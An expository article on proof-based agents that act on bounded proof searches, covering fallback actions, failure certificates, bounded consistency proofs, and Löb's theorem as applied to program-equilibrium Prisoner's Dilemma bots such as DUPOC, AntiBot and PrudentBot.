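# Proof-based agents that reason about their own unprovability and fallback actions

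## Agents that act on proofs, and what they do when they find none

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its action by searching for a mathematical proof. Its designer picks a sentence to prove, a formal theory to prove it in, and a limit on proof length. If the agent finds a proof within the limit, it takes one action. Otherwise it takes another, called the fallback action, which papers also call the default or the else-action. Logicians and decision theorists study these programs because a program is itself a mathematical object, so the theory can describe the agent and sometimes prove things about the agent's own search, even that the search will fail. Most of the work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, played between programs that can read each other's source code.

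The basic design takes four lines:

```
def agent():
    if proof_search(k, φ):    # does S have a proof of φ of length at most k?
        return a
    return b
```

The agent looks for proofs in a theory S, its proof system, and considers only proofs of length at most k, its budget. If it finds a proof of the sentence φ, it takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action b.

Suppose the agent drives a cart that has reached a bridge. Crossing yields 10 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses; waiting yields 3. Let φ be "the bridge holds", a be crossing and b be waiting. To make φ a sentence of arithmetic, the designer writes the plan of the bridge and the weight of the cart as numbers, and defines φ as the statement that a certain load calculation on them gives a positive result. Suppose the bridge is sturdy and the shortest proof of φ takes 4,000 symbols. With a budget of 10,000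 the search succeeds, and the agent crosses and gets 10. With a budget of 1,000 it waits and gets 3, although the bridge would have held. If the bridge is rotten, φ is false, and as long as S proves only true sentences there is no proof of φ at any length, so the agent waits at every budget. The agent gets 0 only if S can prove a falsehood, or if the load calculation misdescribes the bridge, which changing S would not correct.

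A failed search can therefore mean either that the bridge is rotten or that it is good but the proof of this is long. The four lines above handle both cases the same way.

### Proofs, their lengths and their codes

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A typical rule is modus ponens, which lets one infer q from p and "if p then q". Checking such a list is mechanical. The usual choice for S is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, or some extension of it. PA has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA can describe the run of any computer program.

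*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a brute-force search that goes through every string of characters up to a length limit, in alphabetical order, and passes each one to a proof checker. With an alphabet of fifty symbols and a length limit of only 100, there are about 10^170 strings. Running the agent in this form is infeasible, so researchers prove what the search would return instead of running it. The order of the search affects only how long it takes, because the function returns "true" exactly when some string within the limit passes the check. If the right proof happened to come first, the search would return the same answer almost at once.

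Mathematicians usually measure proofs in lines, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, counts symbols, because a three-line proof is not short in any useful sense if its first line is too long to fit on any physical computer. Under this measure, the way S writes numbers matters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count length so that a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves. A sentence about the agent has to mention the agent's budget k. If S needed k symbols to write k, a proof of any such sentence would be too long for the agent's own search to find. Binary notation avoids this problem, since a budget of a million takes only 20 digits.

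The exact length of a proof depends on conventions. Critch lets a proof introduce abbreviations, while Duclaux and colleagues don't use them and count every formula again at each step where it appears. A threshold calculated for one system therefore doesn't carry over to another. This is one reason many results in the field are stated "for all sufficiently large k" without giving a number.

PA is a theory only of numbers, so it can treat proofs and programs only through numbers that stand for them. Logicians call this assignment Gödel coding. The scheme that Duclaux and colleagues use for programs packs two numbers x and y into the single number (x+y)² + y, so the pair (2, 3) becomes 28. The pair can be recovered from 28 because the largest square that does not exceed it is 25, which means x+y is 5. The remainder, 3, is y, so x is 2. Nested pairs can encode a whole program. The code of the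 four-line agent combines a tag for "search", the budget k, the code of φ and the codes of the two branches. "This program returns a" and "this list of formulas is a proof of φ" are then claims about particular numbers.

### Inside the proof system and outside it

With codes in place, S has a sentence for "some number codes a proof of φ in S of length at most k", which is standardly abbreviated □_k φ, or □φ when there is no limit on length. A mathematician who studies S from outside can also assert that such a proof exists, written ⊢_k φ, or ⊢ φ without the limit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that □φ is a sentence that can be used in the middle of a PA proof, while PA ⊢ φ is a person's claim that a proof exists.

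⊢_k φ holds exactly when □_k φ is true of the natural numbers. But only □_k φ is a formula of S, so only it can be a premise in an S-proof, be negated within S, or occur inside another box. Statements in S belong to the object level, and statements about S belong to the meta level. An argument that confuses the two levels can look flawless and still be wrong.

Soundness is a meta-level property of S, meaning that everything S proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. PA is sound because its axioms are true of those numbers and its inference rules preserve truth. Soundness justifies the agent's designer in trusting a successful search, because if S is sound and proves that the bridge holds, then the bridge does hold, at least according to the load calculation.

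Consistency asks for less, namely that S does not prove a contradiction. Write ⊥ for some fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses, inside S, that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns exactly this sentence: if S is consistent, and is a theory like PA or an extension of it with a mechanical list of axioms, then S does not prove ¬□⊥. (Levine derives it as a special case of Löb's theorem, a result about sentences that follow from their own provability.)

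A consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom. This defect would do no harm for the bridge, because a finite calculation settles whether φ holds. Any extension of PA proves the correct result of such a calculation, so a consistent extension cannot also prove the wrong one. A consistent extension of PA can prove a false sentence only if no finite calculation settles it, as with "there is a proof of φ, of any length".

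By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory S cannot prove that any sentence φ is unprovable in S, which is awkward for agents that search S for proofs without a budget. A contradiction implies everything, so S proves that if ⊥ has a proof then φ has one too. A proof of ¬□φ would therefore give a proof of ¬□⊥, which a consistent S does not have. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that "DefectBot cooperates" is unprovable in PA. The stronger theory PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove this, because a PA-proof of cooperation would contradict the PA-proof of defection and make PA inconsistent.

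A budget of k on proof length changes this, because only finitely many strings have length at most k. S can therefore prove or refute □_k φ by a check of every such string, although the proof that none of them proves φ may be longer than k.

One more tool lets φ refer to the agent that searches for it. The diagonal lemma concerns formulas F(x) with one open place for a number. For each such formula there is a sentence ψ for which

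S ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. In effect ψ attributes the property F to itself. The construction takes three steps:

1. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence that results from putting θ's own code into its open place. This is a computable function, so S can express it.
2. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)).
3. Let ψ be β(⌜β⌝).

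By definition, ψ is equivalent to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is the code of ψ, since ψ is β(⌜β⌝). If F(x) is "x has no proof in S", ψ is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. Critch proves a version with parameters, in which ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, k) holds for all k at once, so one argument covers every budget. Kleene's recursion theorem provides the same self-reference for programs, which programmers call quining. It lets the sentence φ in the four-line agent contain the agent's own source code without an infinite regress.

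### Three statements about a failed search

Three claims about an empty-handed agent sound much alike in English.

| In words | In symbols | For the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| φ has no proof within k | ⊬_k φ | No short proof shows that the bridge holds |
| The negation of φ has a proof within k | ⊢_k ¬φ | A short proof shows that the bridge does not hold |
| S proves that φ has no proof within k | ⊢ ¬□_k φ | S has a proof, of some length, that the search comes up empty |

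The only condition for the fallback is ⊬_k φ. The agent does not look for a proof of ¬φ unless its designer adds a search for one.

If ¬φ has a proof within k, then φ has no proof, since otherwise S would prove both. If S proves ¬□_k φ, then the search for a proof of φ within k fails. Duclaux and colleagues derive both implications from soundness, but consistency is enough. For the second, if φ had a proof within k, S could check it step by step and prove □_k φ, contradicting its proof of ¬□_k φ.

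In the other direction, a failed search for φ does not imply that S can prove ¬φ. In the sturdy bridge example, where the proof of φ takes 4,000 symbols, a search with a budget of 1,000 fails, yet ¬φ has no proof of any length because it is false. S can prove that the search fails by checking the finitely many candidate proofs, but this second proof may itself exceed the budget. So ⊢ ¬□_k φ can be true while the stronger claim ⊢_k ¬□_k φ, which also limits the length of the second proof, is false. For a fixed φ and k, the search fails exactly when S can prove, with no limit on length, that it fails. A short proof of ¬φ implies both, but neither implies that such a proof exists. For an agent with no budget, failure no longer implies that S can prove the failure, because a consistent S never proves ¬□φ.

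### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the DUPOC agent

The bridge does not react to the agent. Things get harder when φ concerns another program that reads the agent's code, and the standard setting for that is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D), with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If both defect for that reason, each gets 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. These payoffs come from Duclaux and colleagues. Critch uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the difference doesn't matter here because the programs below don't use the payoffs.

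In the open-source version, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can sustain cooperation, using a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

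The DUPOC agent ("defect unless proof of cooperation") looks at what the opponent does and ignores how its programmer wrote it:

```
def DUPOC_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp(DUPOC_k) = C"):
        return C
    return D
```

DUPOC is the basic agent with "the opponent cooperates with me" as φ, cooperation as a and defection as the fallback. Against DefectBot, φ is false, so by soundness the search finds no proof at any budget and DUPOC defects. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, φ is true and easy to prove. DUPOC cooperates once k is large enough to hold the proof, and both players get 2. With a smaller k, DUPOC defects and gets 3 while CooperateBot gets −1, so the weaker search earns more in this case. Any other opponent that would cooperate also gets −1 if its code is too complicated for DUPOC to prove φ within k.

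No opponent can exploit DUPOC, meaning that DUPOC never receives the payoff of −1. It cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, and by soundness the opponent does cooperate. Critch and colleagues state this result for every opponent and every k.

That guarantee depends on which action is the fallback. The CUPOD agent ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the same program with C and D exchanged. Critch and colleagues set it against DefectBot with two limits on proof length. Ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD falls back on cooperation and gets −1. With a limit of a billion characters, which they estimate at around 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily, so CUPOD defects and both players get 0.

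When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, φ is true only if the search for a proof of it succeeds. Löb's theorem shows that the search does succeed when the budget is large enough, so both copies cooperate. Soundness and reading the code are not enough to establish this.

### Where these agents come from

The design goes back to posts on the forum LessWrong in 2010. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, the user cousin_it described a program that searches proofs up to a maximum length for statements of the form "if the agent does A, the world yields utility U", then takes the action with the largest U it has found. The same user's wiki page *AI cooperation in practice* adds an explicit fallback. The program looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all of these searches fail. In the forum version, cousin_it warned that the proof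 was "probably wrong or incomplete", and later thanked readers for checking it. Barasz and colleagues gave the name FairBot to the version of DUPOC with no limit on proof length, and credited the first proof that it cooperates with itself to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Allowing proofs of any length simplifies the logic, but it means their agents are formulas that no computer could run as written. Critch restored the limit in 2016 with a bounded FairBot, and published a journal version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell renamed the program DUPOC and set out ten open problems. They still required only that the proof system S extend PA and meet a list of efficiency assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues replaced those assumptions with a specific system, PA with two added constants for the two actions, and checked their theorems about it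 in the proof assistant Lean 4.

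## Proving that the agent's own search will fail

An agent takes its fallback action when its search fails. Other programs can often use a proof that the search fails, and sometimes the agent itself can too. A failure certificate is an S-proof of ¬□_k φ, which means that φ has no proof of length at most k. A certificate exists whenever the search fails. The practical question is how long it is, and above all whether an agent with budget k can find one for another search with budget k.

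### AntiBot

For each budget k, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G_k for which

S ⊢ G_k ↔ ¬□_k G_k.

In English, G_k is "This sentence has no proof of length at most k." If G_k had such a proof, S could prove □_k G_k by checking that proof line by line. But S would also prove ¬□_k G_k from G_k, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, G_k has no proof of length at most k, which means G_k is true.

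Gödel's original sentence has no such limit, and a consistent S doesn't prove it at any length. But S proves G_k by checking each string of length at most k and finding that none is a proof of G_k. This establishes ¬□_k G_k, from which G_k follows. The proof is longer than k, so it doesn't conflict with G_k.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program built on the same idea. AntiBot searches for a proof that it defects, and cooperates if it finds one:

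```
def AntiBot_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot_k(opp) = D"):
        return C
    return D
```

Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot_k(opp) = D". The opponent makes no difference, since AntiBot never examines it. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose φ has a proof of length at most k. The search finds it, so AntiBot cooperates. But S is sound, so φ is true and AntiBot defects. A program returns only one action, so φ has no proof within k.
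2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot takes its fallback action, which is to defect.
3. So φ is true.
4. By step 1, S has no proof of this true sentence within k.

A search of budget k can fail even though S cannot prove within k that the agent takes its fallback. AntiBot is an example at every k.

A certificate that AntiBot's search will fail must be nearly as long as the search's limit of k symbols, or longer. Suppose S proves ¬□_k φ in m symbols. Adding r symbols that derive AntiBot's action from its code turns this into a proof of φ, so m + r must exceed k. The added symbols must include k, but k has few digits in binary, so r is small compared with k.

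Steps 1 to 4 fit in a paragraph, but S has no version of them within the bound k because step 1 uses the soundness of S. Consistency would be enough, as it was for G_k, but S cannot prove its own consistency. It can prove only a limited form of it, and the length of a failure certificate depends on how long those proofs are.

### The price of a certificate

Con(n) is the sentence of S that formalizes the claim that no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs of that length to check. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S doesn't prove that Con(n) holds for every n.

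If S had a contradiction of length slightly below k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of φ, whatever φ is, and the search would succeed. S can therefore derive Con(n) from ¬□_k φ for some n slightly below k, so any failure certificate yields a proof of that Con(n).

This applies even when φ is plainly false. In the rotten bridge example, suppose S refutes φ ("the bridge holds") with a load calculation of 300 symbols, and the agent's budget is 10,000 symbols. The refutation doesn't certify that the agent's search fails, because it doesn't rule out that S also proves φ. Con(n), for an n slightly above 10,300, rules out a proof of φ within the budget, because combining such a proof with the refutation would give a contradiction of at most n symbols. So if φ has a short refutation, a certificate is about as long as a proof of Con(n) with n close to k.

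Proving that the search will fail can be harder when φ is true but its shortest proof is longer than k. S then has no refutation of φ to build on, and Con(n) alone doesn't rule out a short proof of φ. If every failed search had a certificate of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which would mean that whenever a problem's "yes" answers have short checkable proofs, its "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

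The obvious way to prove Con(n) is to check every string, but Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with n. With only 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of length 100. Pudlák (2017) reports in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that PA has far shorter proofs of Con(n) for PA, with length polynomial in n, a result he published in 1986. If the polynomial were n³, the proof of Con(100) would be a million symbols long.

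These shorter proofs adapt the usual way to prove a theory consistent, which is to define truth for its formulas and then show that the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth and 0 = 1 is not true. PA cannot define truth for all of its own formulas, but it can for those in a proof of length at most n, because their complexity is limited. The definition has to grow with n, but only polynomially. The same bound should hold for the system of Duclaux and colleagues, whose only axiom beyond PA is that one of its two action constants is 0 and the other is 1. Replacing the constants by 0 and 1 turns a proof in that system into a PA-proof of nearly the same length.

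There is also a lower bound. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pudlák, in 1986, showed that for some ε > 0 no proof of Con(n) is shorter than n^ε. The argument runs through G_k, and it takes place inside S:

1. Suppose G_k has a proof of length at most k.
2. Then S can check that proof, and so has a proof of □_k G_k. Let p(k) be an upper limit on the length of this second proof, where p is a polynomial.
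3. S also has a short proof of ¬□_k G_k from G_k. Together these give a contradiction of length about p(k).
4. So if Con(n) holds for an n slightly above p(k), G_k has no proof within k, which means that G_k is true.

Because this derivation of G_k from Con(n) is short and every proof of G_k is longer than k, every proof of Con(n) must be at least nearly that long. If p(k) is k², then n is about k², and a proof of Con(n) needs at least about √n symbols. Pudlák notes that, in general, shorter proofs in the checking step give a larger lower bound. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for the checking step in their own system. This argument alone would then give a bound of n^(1/16), which is between two and three symbols for n = 1,000,000.

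In 1987 Pudlák sharpened both bounds for proofs that may also use Rosser's C-rule. This rule lets a proof go from "there is an x with property F" to "c has property F", where c is a new name, so later lines can refer to c without repeating F. Urquhart cites the 1987 lower bound in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (2018), a message to a logic mailing list. In the table, a "sequential" theory is roughly one that can code finite sequences of its objects.

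| Length of the shortest proof of Con(n) in the theory itself | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|
| at least n^ε, for some ε > 0 | PA and other sufficiently strong arithmetical theories |
| at most polynomial in n | finitely axiomatised sequential theories; also PA |
| at least about n/(log n)² | proofs that may use the C-rule |
| at most a constant times n | finitely axiomatised sequential theories, with the C-rule |

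The useful question for an agent with budget k is whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and believe it is open. The 1987 bounds don't settle it. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, the lower bound for n = 1,000,000 is about 2,500 symbols, which doesn't rule out a proof within a million. The linear upper bound covers only theories with finitely many axioms, and PA has infinitely many induction axioms that no finite list can replace. Even if the upper bound did cover PA, a constant of 3 would make it three times the budget.

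The papers also write proofs differently. Duclaux and colleagues arrange a proof as a tree and count the whole list of formulas at every node, whereas Pudlák lets later lines reuse earlier ones freely. He warns that rewriting such a proof as a tree may increase its length exponentially. Freund and Pakhomov cite a result of Jan Krajíček showing that the increase can be kept polynomial. Even a polynomial increase matters here, because a length of about n, once squared, is still polynomial in n but no longer about n.

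### Outcomes that turn on the open question

CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD, the agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. To recognise CUPOD, it searches for a proof that the opponent's code is CUPOD's code:

```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp = CUPOD_k"):
        return D
    return C
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot and DUPOC play each other with the same budget k. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of "DUPOC_k = CUPOD_k". That sentence is false, so by soundness it has no proof of any length, and CupodTrollBot cooperates at every budget. DUPOC searches for a proof of this cooperation, "CupodTrollBot_k(DUPOC_k) = C". The sentence is true only because CupodTrollBot's search of budget k finds no proof, and DUPOC has to prove the sentence within the same k.

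Duclaux and colleagues show what would follow if it did. Suppose that S has a proof, of length at most k, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails, so a few more lines give ¬□_k("DUPOC_k = CUPOD_k"). As with any failure certificate, S can then derive that it has no contradiction of length slightly below k. With the error terms, the result for all large k is:

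if ⊢_k "CupodTrollBot_k(DUPOC_k) = C", then ⊢_{k + O(log² k)} Con(k − O(log k)).

Here O(log k) means at most some constant times log k. These terms appear because the added lines contain the number k written out. For k = 1,000,000, log k in base 2 is about 20. If the hidden constants were all 1, a proof within DUPOC's budget would give a proof of Con(999,980) with at most 1,000,400 symbols.

So if the shortest proofs of Con(n) take 2n symbols, DUPOC finds nothing and defects for all large k, getting 3 while CupodTrollBot gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues state only this direction of the reduction, but the reasoning about the rotten bridge suggests a converse. S refutes "DUPOC_k = CUPOD_k" with a short calculation, so a proof of Con(n) for an n slightly above k would suffice to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If such proofs take only n/2 symbols, this proof fits within DUPOC's search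 limit, DUPOC cooperates, and both players get 2. If they take almost exactly n symbols, the outcome depends on the small terms.

CupodTrollBot could avoid this problem by comparing the two programs directly, character by character. For large k, it would still act the same way against each opponent. But a proof in S can trace a direct comparison step by step in few symbols, so DUPOC would find its proof and cooperate. CupodTrollBot risks getting −1 instead of 2 by using a proof search where a simple comparison would do.

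DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DUPOC's search fails against DefectBot, so DUPOC defects there and DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC_k needs a proof within k that DBot cooperates, which amounts to proving that DUPOC_k's own search fails against DefectBot. Nobody has shown whether this proof fits within k.

Duclaux and colleagues define the hinge of a match as the statement that such a hypothesis has a proof within the budget. Of the 78 pairings of their twelve programs, they decide 69 and prove that the other nine depend on hinges. When they need a single answer, they assume by convention that the certificates don't fit within the budget, but none of their theorems depends on this assumption.

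They also test how much the convention matters by simulating populations in which programs that earn more become more common. In their main set of eight programs, the outcomes of two pairings depend on whether the certificates fit, which is an open question. If the certificates don't fit, all 1,000 simulated populations reach full cooperation. If they do, 959 reach it and 41 are still at full defection when the simulation ends. The answer therefore makes little difference to the populations in these runs, although it completely changes the outcomes of the individual matches.

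### PrudentBot

DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as the main defect of FairBot, their version of DUPOC with no limit on proof length, and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

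Opponents such as FairBot should pass PrudentBot's DefectBot check, because they defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects because its proof search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove this failure. FairBot searches PA without a budget, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails. The original version of PrudentBot therefore runs the check in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove that FairBot's search fails.

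PrudentBot still searches in PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates. PA can confirm that PA+1 proves FairBot defects against DefectBot, because this only requires checking a finite proof. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA proves both statements of cooperation, so the two programs cooperate.

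The same reasoning makes PrudentBot cooperate with a copy of itself. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only on a PA-proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that no such proof exists. If the DefectBot check also ran in PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate with its copy. If the check ran in a theory stronger than PA+1, more opponents would pass it. Barasz and colleagues point out that this would be just as safe, because PrudentBot would still cooperate only on a proof that the opponent cooperates.

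Critch and colleagues asked, as one of their ten open problems, for a version of PrudentBot with a budget. Duclaux and colleagues supply one, which runs both searches in the same S with the same k:

```
def PrudentBot_k(opp):
    if (proof_search(k, "opp(PrudentBot_k) = C")
            and proof_search(k, "opp(DefectBot) = D")):
        return C
    return D
```

Against DUPOC_k, PrudentBot's DefectBot check succeeds only if S proves within k that DUPOC_k defects against DefectBot, which is the same certificate that DUPOC needed against DBot. If the certificate fits within k, PrudentBot and DUPOC cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, PrudentBot defects, so DUPOC's hypothesis is false, DUPOC defects too, and both get 0. PrudentBot's match against its own copy also depends on whether a certificate fits within the bound, with the same two possible results.

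Barasz and colleagues remark that all their theorems hold for bounded agents "with the right parameters". No one has proved that a large enough k for every search is sufficient for PrudentBot. When both searches get the same k, a larger k also makes the certificate longer.

### Larger budgets and stronger theories

The designer of a bounded PrudentBot can give the DefectBot check a larger budget K and leave the other search at k. By the polynomial upper bound, some K polynomial in k is enough for the check to find its certificate against DUPOC_k. If a certificate for a search of budget k were k² symbols long, for example, the check would need a budget of 1,000,000 against DUPOC with a budget of 1,000.

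This also makes DUPOC's task harder. DUPOC_k cooperates only if it finds a proof, within k, that PrudentBot cooperates, and that proof has to show that PrudentBot's larger search succeeds. If the certificate is longer than k, a proof within DUPOC's budget can't include it in full and would instead need a short general argument that for every k a certificate of length at most K exists. Such an argument is plausible because the polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) use the same construction for all n, but Duclaux and colleagues don't consider the two-budget version.

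If each agent has a single search, larger budgets can't help both sides at once. Keep the illustrative assumption that certifying the failure of a search with budget k requires a budget of k², and let Alice's agent have budget a and Bob's agent budget b. Alice's agent can certify that Bob's search fails only if a is at least b², and Bob's agent can certify that Alice's fails only if b is at least a². Together, these conditions require a to be at least a⁴, which is impossible for any budget above 1. For example, if Alice's agent has a budget of 1,000, Bob's needs 1,000,000, and Alice's would then need 10^12 to match it. The same problem arises whenever the required budget is above k. If certificates for easily refuted sentences turn out to need less than k, two agents with equal budgets could each certify that the other's search fails. AntiBot would remain an exception, since its certificate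 always needs nearly k or more.

Giving each agent two searches can avoid the race. Suppose that each agent uses a search of budget 1,000 to decide whether to cooperate, and a search of budget 1,000,000 to look for certificates about the other agent. If certifying the failure of a search of budget k takes a budget of k², each agent can certify the failure of the other's smaller search. This is enough for PrudentBot's DefectBot check when it plays its copy, because PrudentBot defects if either search fails, and the smaller one fails against DefectBot. Neither agent could certify the failure of the other's larger search, so the designer has to make sure that nothing depends on such a certificate.

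A stronger theory makes certificates much shorter. If a theory T proves that S is consistent, it proves Con(n) for S by substituting n into the general statement. Pudlák notes that the length of this proof is only logarithmic in n. A bounded PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot check in PA+1 would therefore find its certificate against a PA-based DUPOC well within k. The certificate is also short enough for DUPOC to verify that PrudentBot finds it. Someone who trusts PA because its axioms are true has no reason to distrust PA+1, whose only new axiom is that PA is consistent.

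However, agents using PA now face a harder problem if they need to certify that a search in PA+1 fails, because PA would have to prove that PA+1 has no contradiction of length about k. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of such statements. Freund and Pakhomov describe the question as still open and explain that a proof of the conjecture is unlikely to come soon because it would imply that P ≠ NP.

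A smaller strengthening avoids that drawback. Freund and Pakhomov consider the "slow consistency" of PA, which is weaker than ordinary consistency but still not provable in PA. They show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA extended by this statement. But the extended theory doesn't prove that PA is consistent, so it doesn't get the logarithmic certificates by substituting n into a general statement. If both agents move to PA+1 instead, they face the original problem again, since each then needs certificates about searches in PA+1.

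A designer can also accept that other programs won't recognise the agent's fallbacks. DUPOC remains safe from exploitation, because that safety depends only on soundness. But the designer loses cooperation that depends on such recognition, as when PrudentBot and DUPOC both end with 0. The loss is smaller if the action that others need to predict is the one the agent takes when its search succeeds. A proof that a search succeeds only has to exhibit what the search finds, and S can check a proof of length ℓ in a number of steps polynomial in ℓ. When the agent finds a proof much shorter than its budget, other agents with the same budget can usually verify that it does.

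## Claims about the agent's action that make themselves true

When two DUPOC agents meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other cooperates. Critch (2016) proves that for large k both agents find such a proof and cooperate. The natural guess is that both searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues give the reasoning behind this guess, and Critch considers much the same one. To prove that its opponent cooperates, an agent would have to prove that the opponent finds a proof, which would be a proof about the agent's own search, and so on without end. A proof of at most k symbols cannot contain an endless regress, so by this reasoning both agents would fall back on defection.

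The code seems to allow both outcomes. Let φ be "DUPOC_k(DUPOC_k) = C". If φ has a proof within k, both copies find it and cooperate, so φ is true. If φ has no proof within k, both copies defect, so φ is false, and a sound S should indeed have no proof of it. The code establishes only that φ ↔ □_k φ, so φ is equivalent to its own provability, unlike AntiBot's sentence, which was equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence of this kind is provable when there is no limit on proof length. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and his argument gives a more general theorem.

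### Löb's theorem

For any sentence φ,

if S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is that S itself proves □φ → φ. Someone who trusts S believes this implication for every φ, but by the theorem S proves it only when S also proves φ. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove the reflection principle, which asserts the implication for all sentences.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for its extensions with a mechanical list of axioms:

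- **Necessitation:** if S ⊢ A, then S ⊢ □A. Given a proof of A, S can check it line by line.
- **Distribution:** S ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Putting a proof of A → B next to a proof of A and adding one modus ponens gives a proof of B.
- **Inner necessitation:** S ⊢ □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but now as a theorem of S.

By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ for which S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In English, ψ is "If this sentence is provable, then φ." Suppose S ⊢ □φ → φ. Then S proves each of these lines:

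1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution from line 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by inner necessitation.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the hypothesis □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
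10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument is simple for FairBot because its proof search has no limit. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". PA proves □φ → φ from FairBot's code, since FairBot cooperates if its search succeeds. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't need identical code. Levine takes φ to be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, then each half does too, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves □φ → φ and therefore φ. Two FairBots written in different programming languages would cooperate, unlike two versions of Tennenholtz's program.

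The ten-line proof shows that the natural guess is wrong, but not why. It is more helpful here to prove Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S ⊢ □φ → φ, and add to S the assumption ¬φ, that the two agents defect. The extended theory proves ¬□φ, which says that S does not prove φ. This implies that S + ¬φ is consistent, so the extended theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory does that. So ¬φ contradicts S, and S therefore proves φ.

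Assuming mutual defection inside S implies that the search for φ fails, but S can never prove that an unlimited search fails. This is the problem with mutual defection, which looked possible because it fits the code. The ten-line proof of cooperation uses ψ and never nests more than two boxes, so it doesn't have to go through the levels one at a time ("the opponent proves that I prove that the opponent proves"), as the regress argument assumes any such proof must.

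### The bounded theorem

An agent with a budget needs a version of Löb's theorem about □_k. Replacing □ with □_k in the theorem, for a fixed k, gives a false statement. When φ is ⊥, the formula □_k ⊥ → ⊥ is Con(k), which S proves for each particular k, so the modified theorem would imply that S proves ⊥.

Critch's theorem avoids this by asking for a single proof that covers all budgets. Let φ(k) be a formula with k as its only free variable. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem states:

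if S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_k φ(k) → φ(k)) for some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that ⊢_k φ(k) for every k > k₂.

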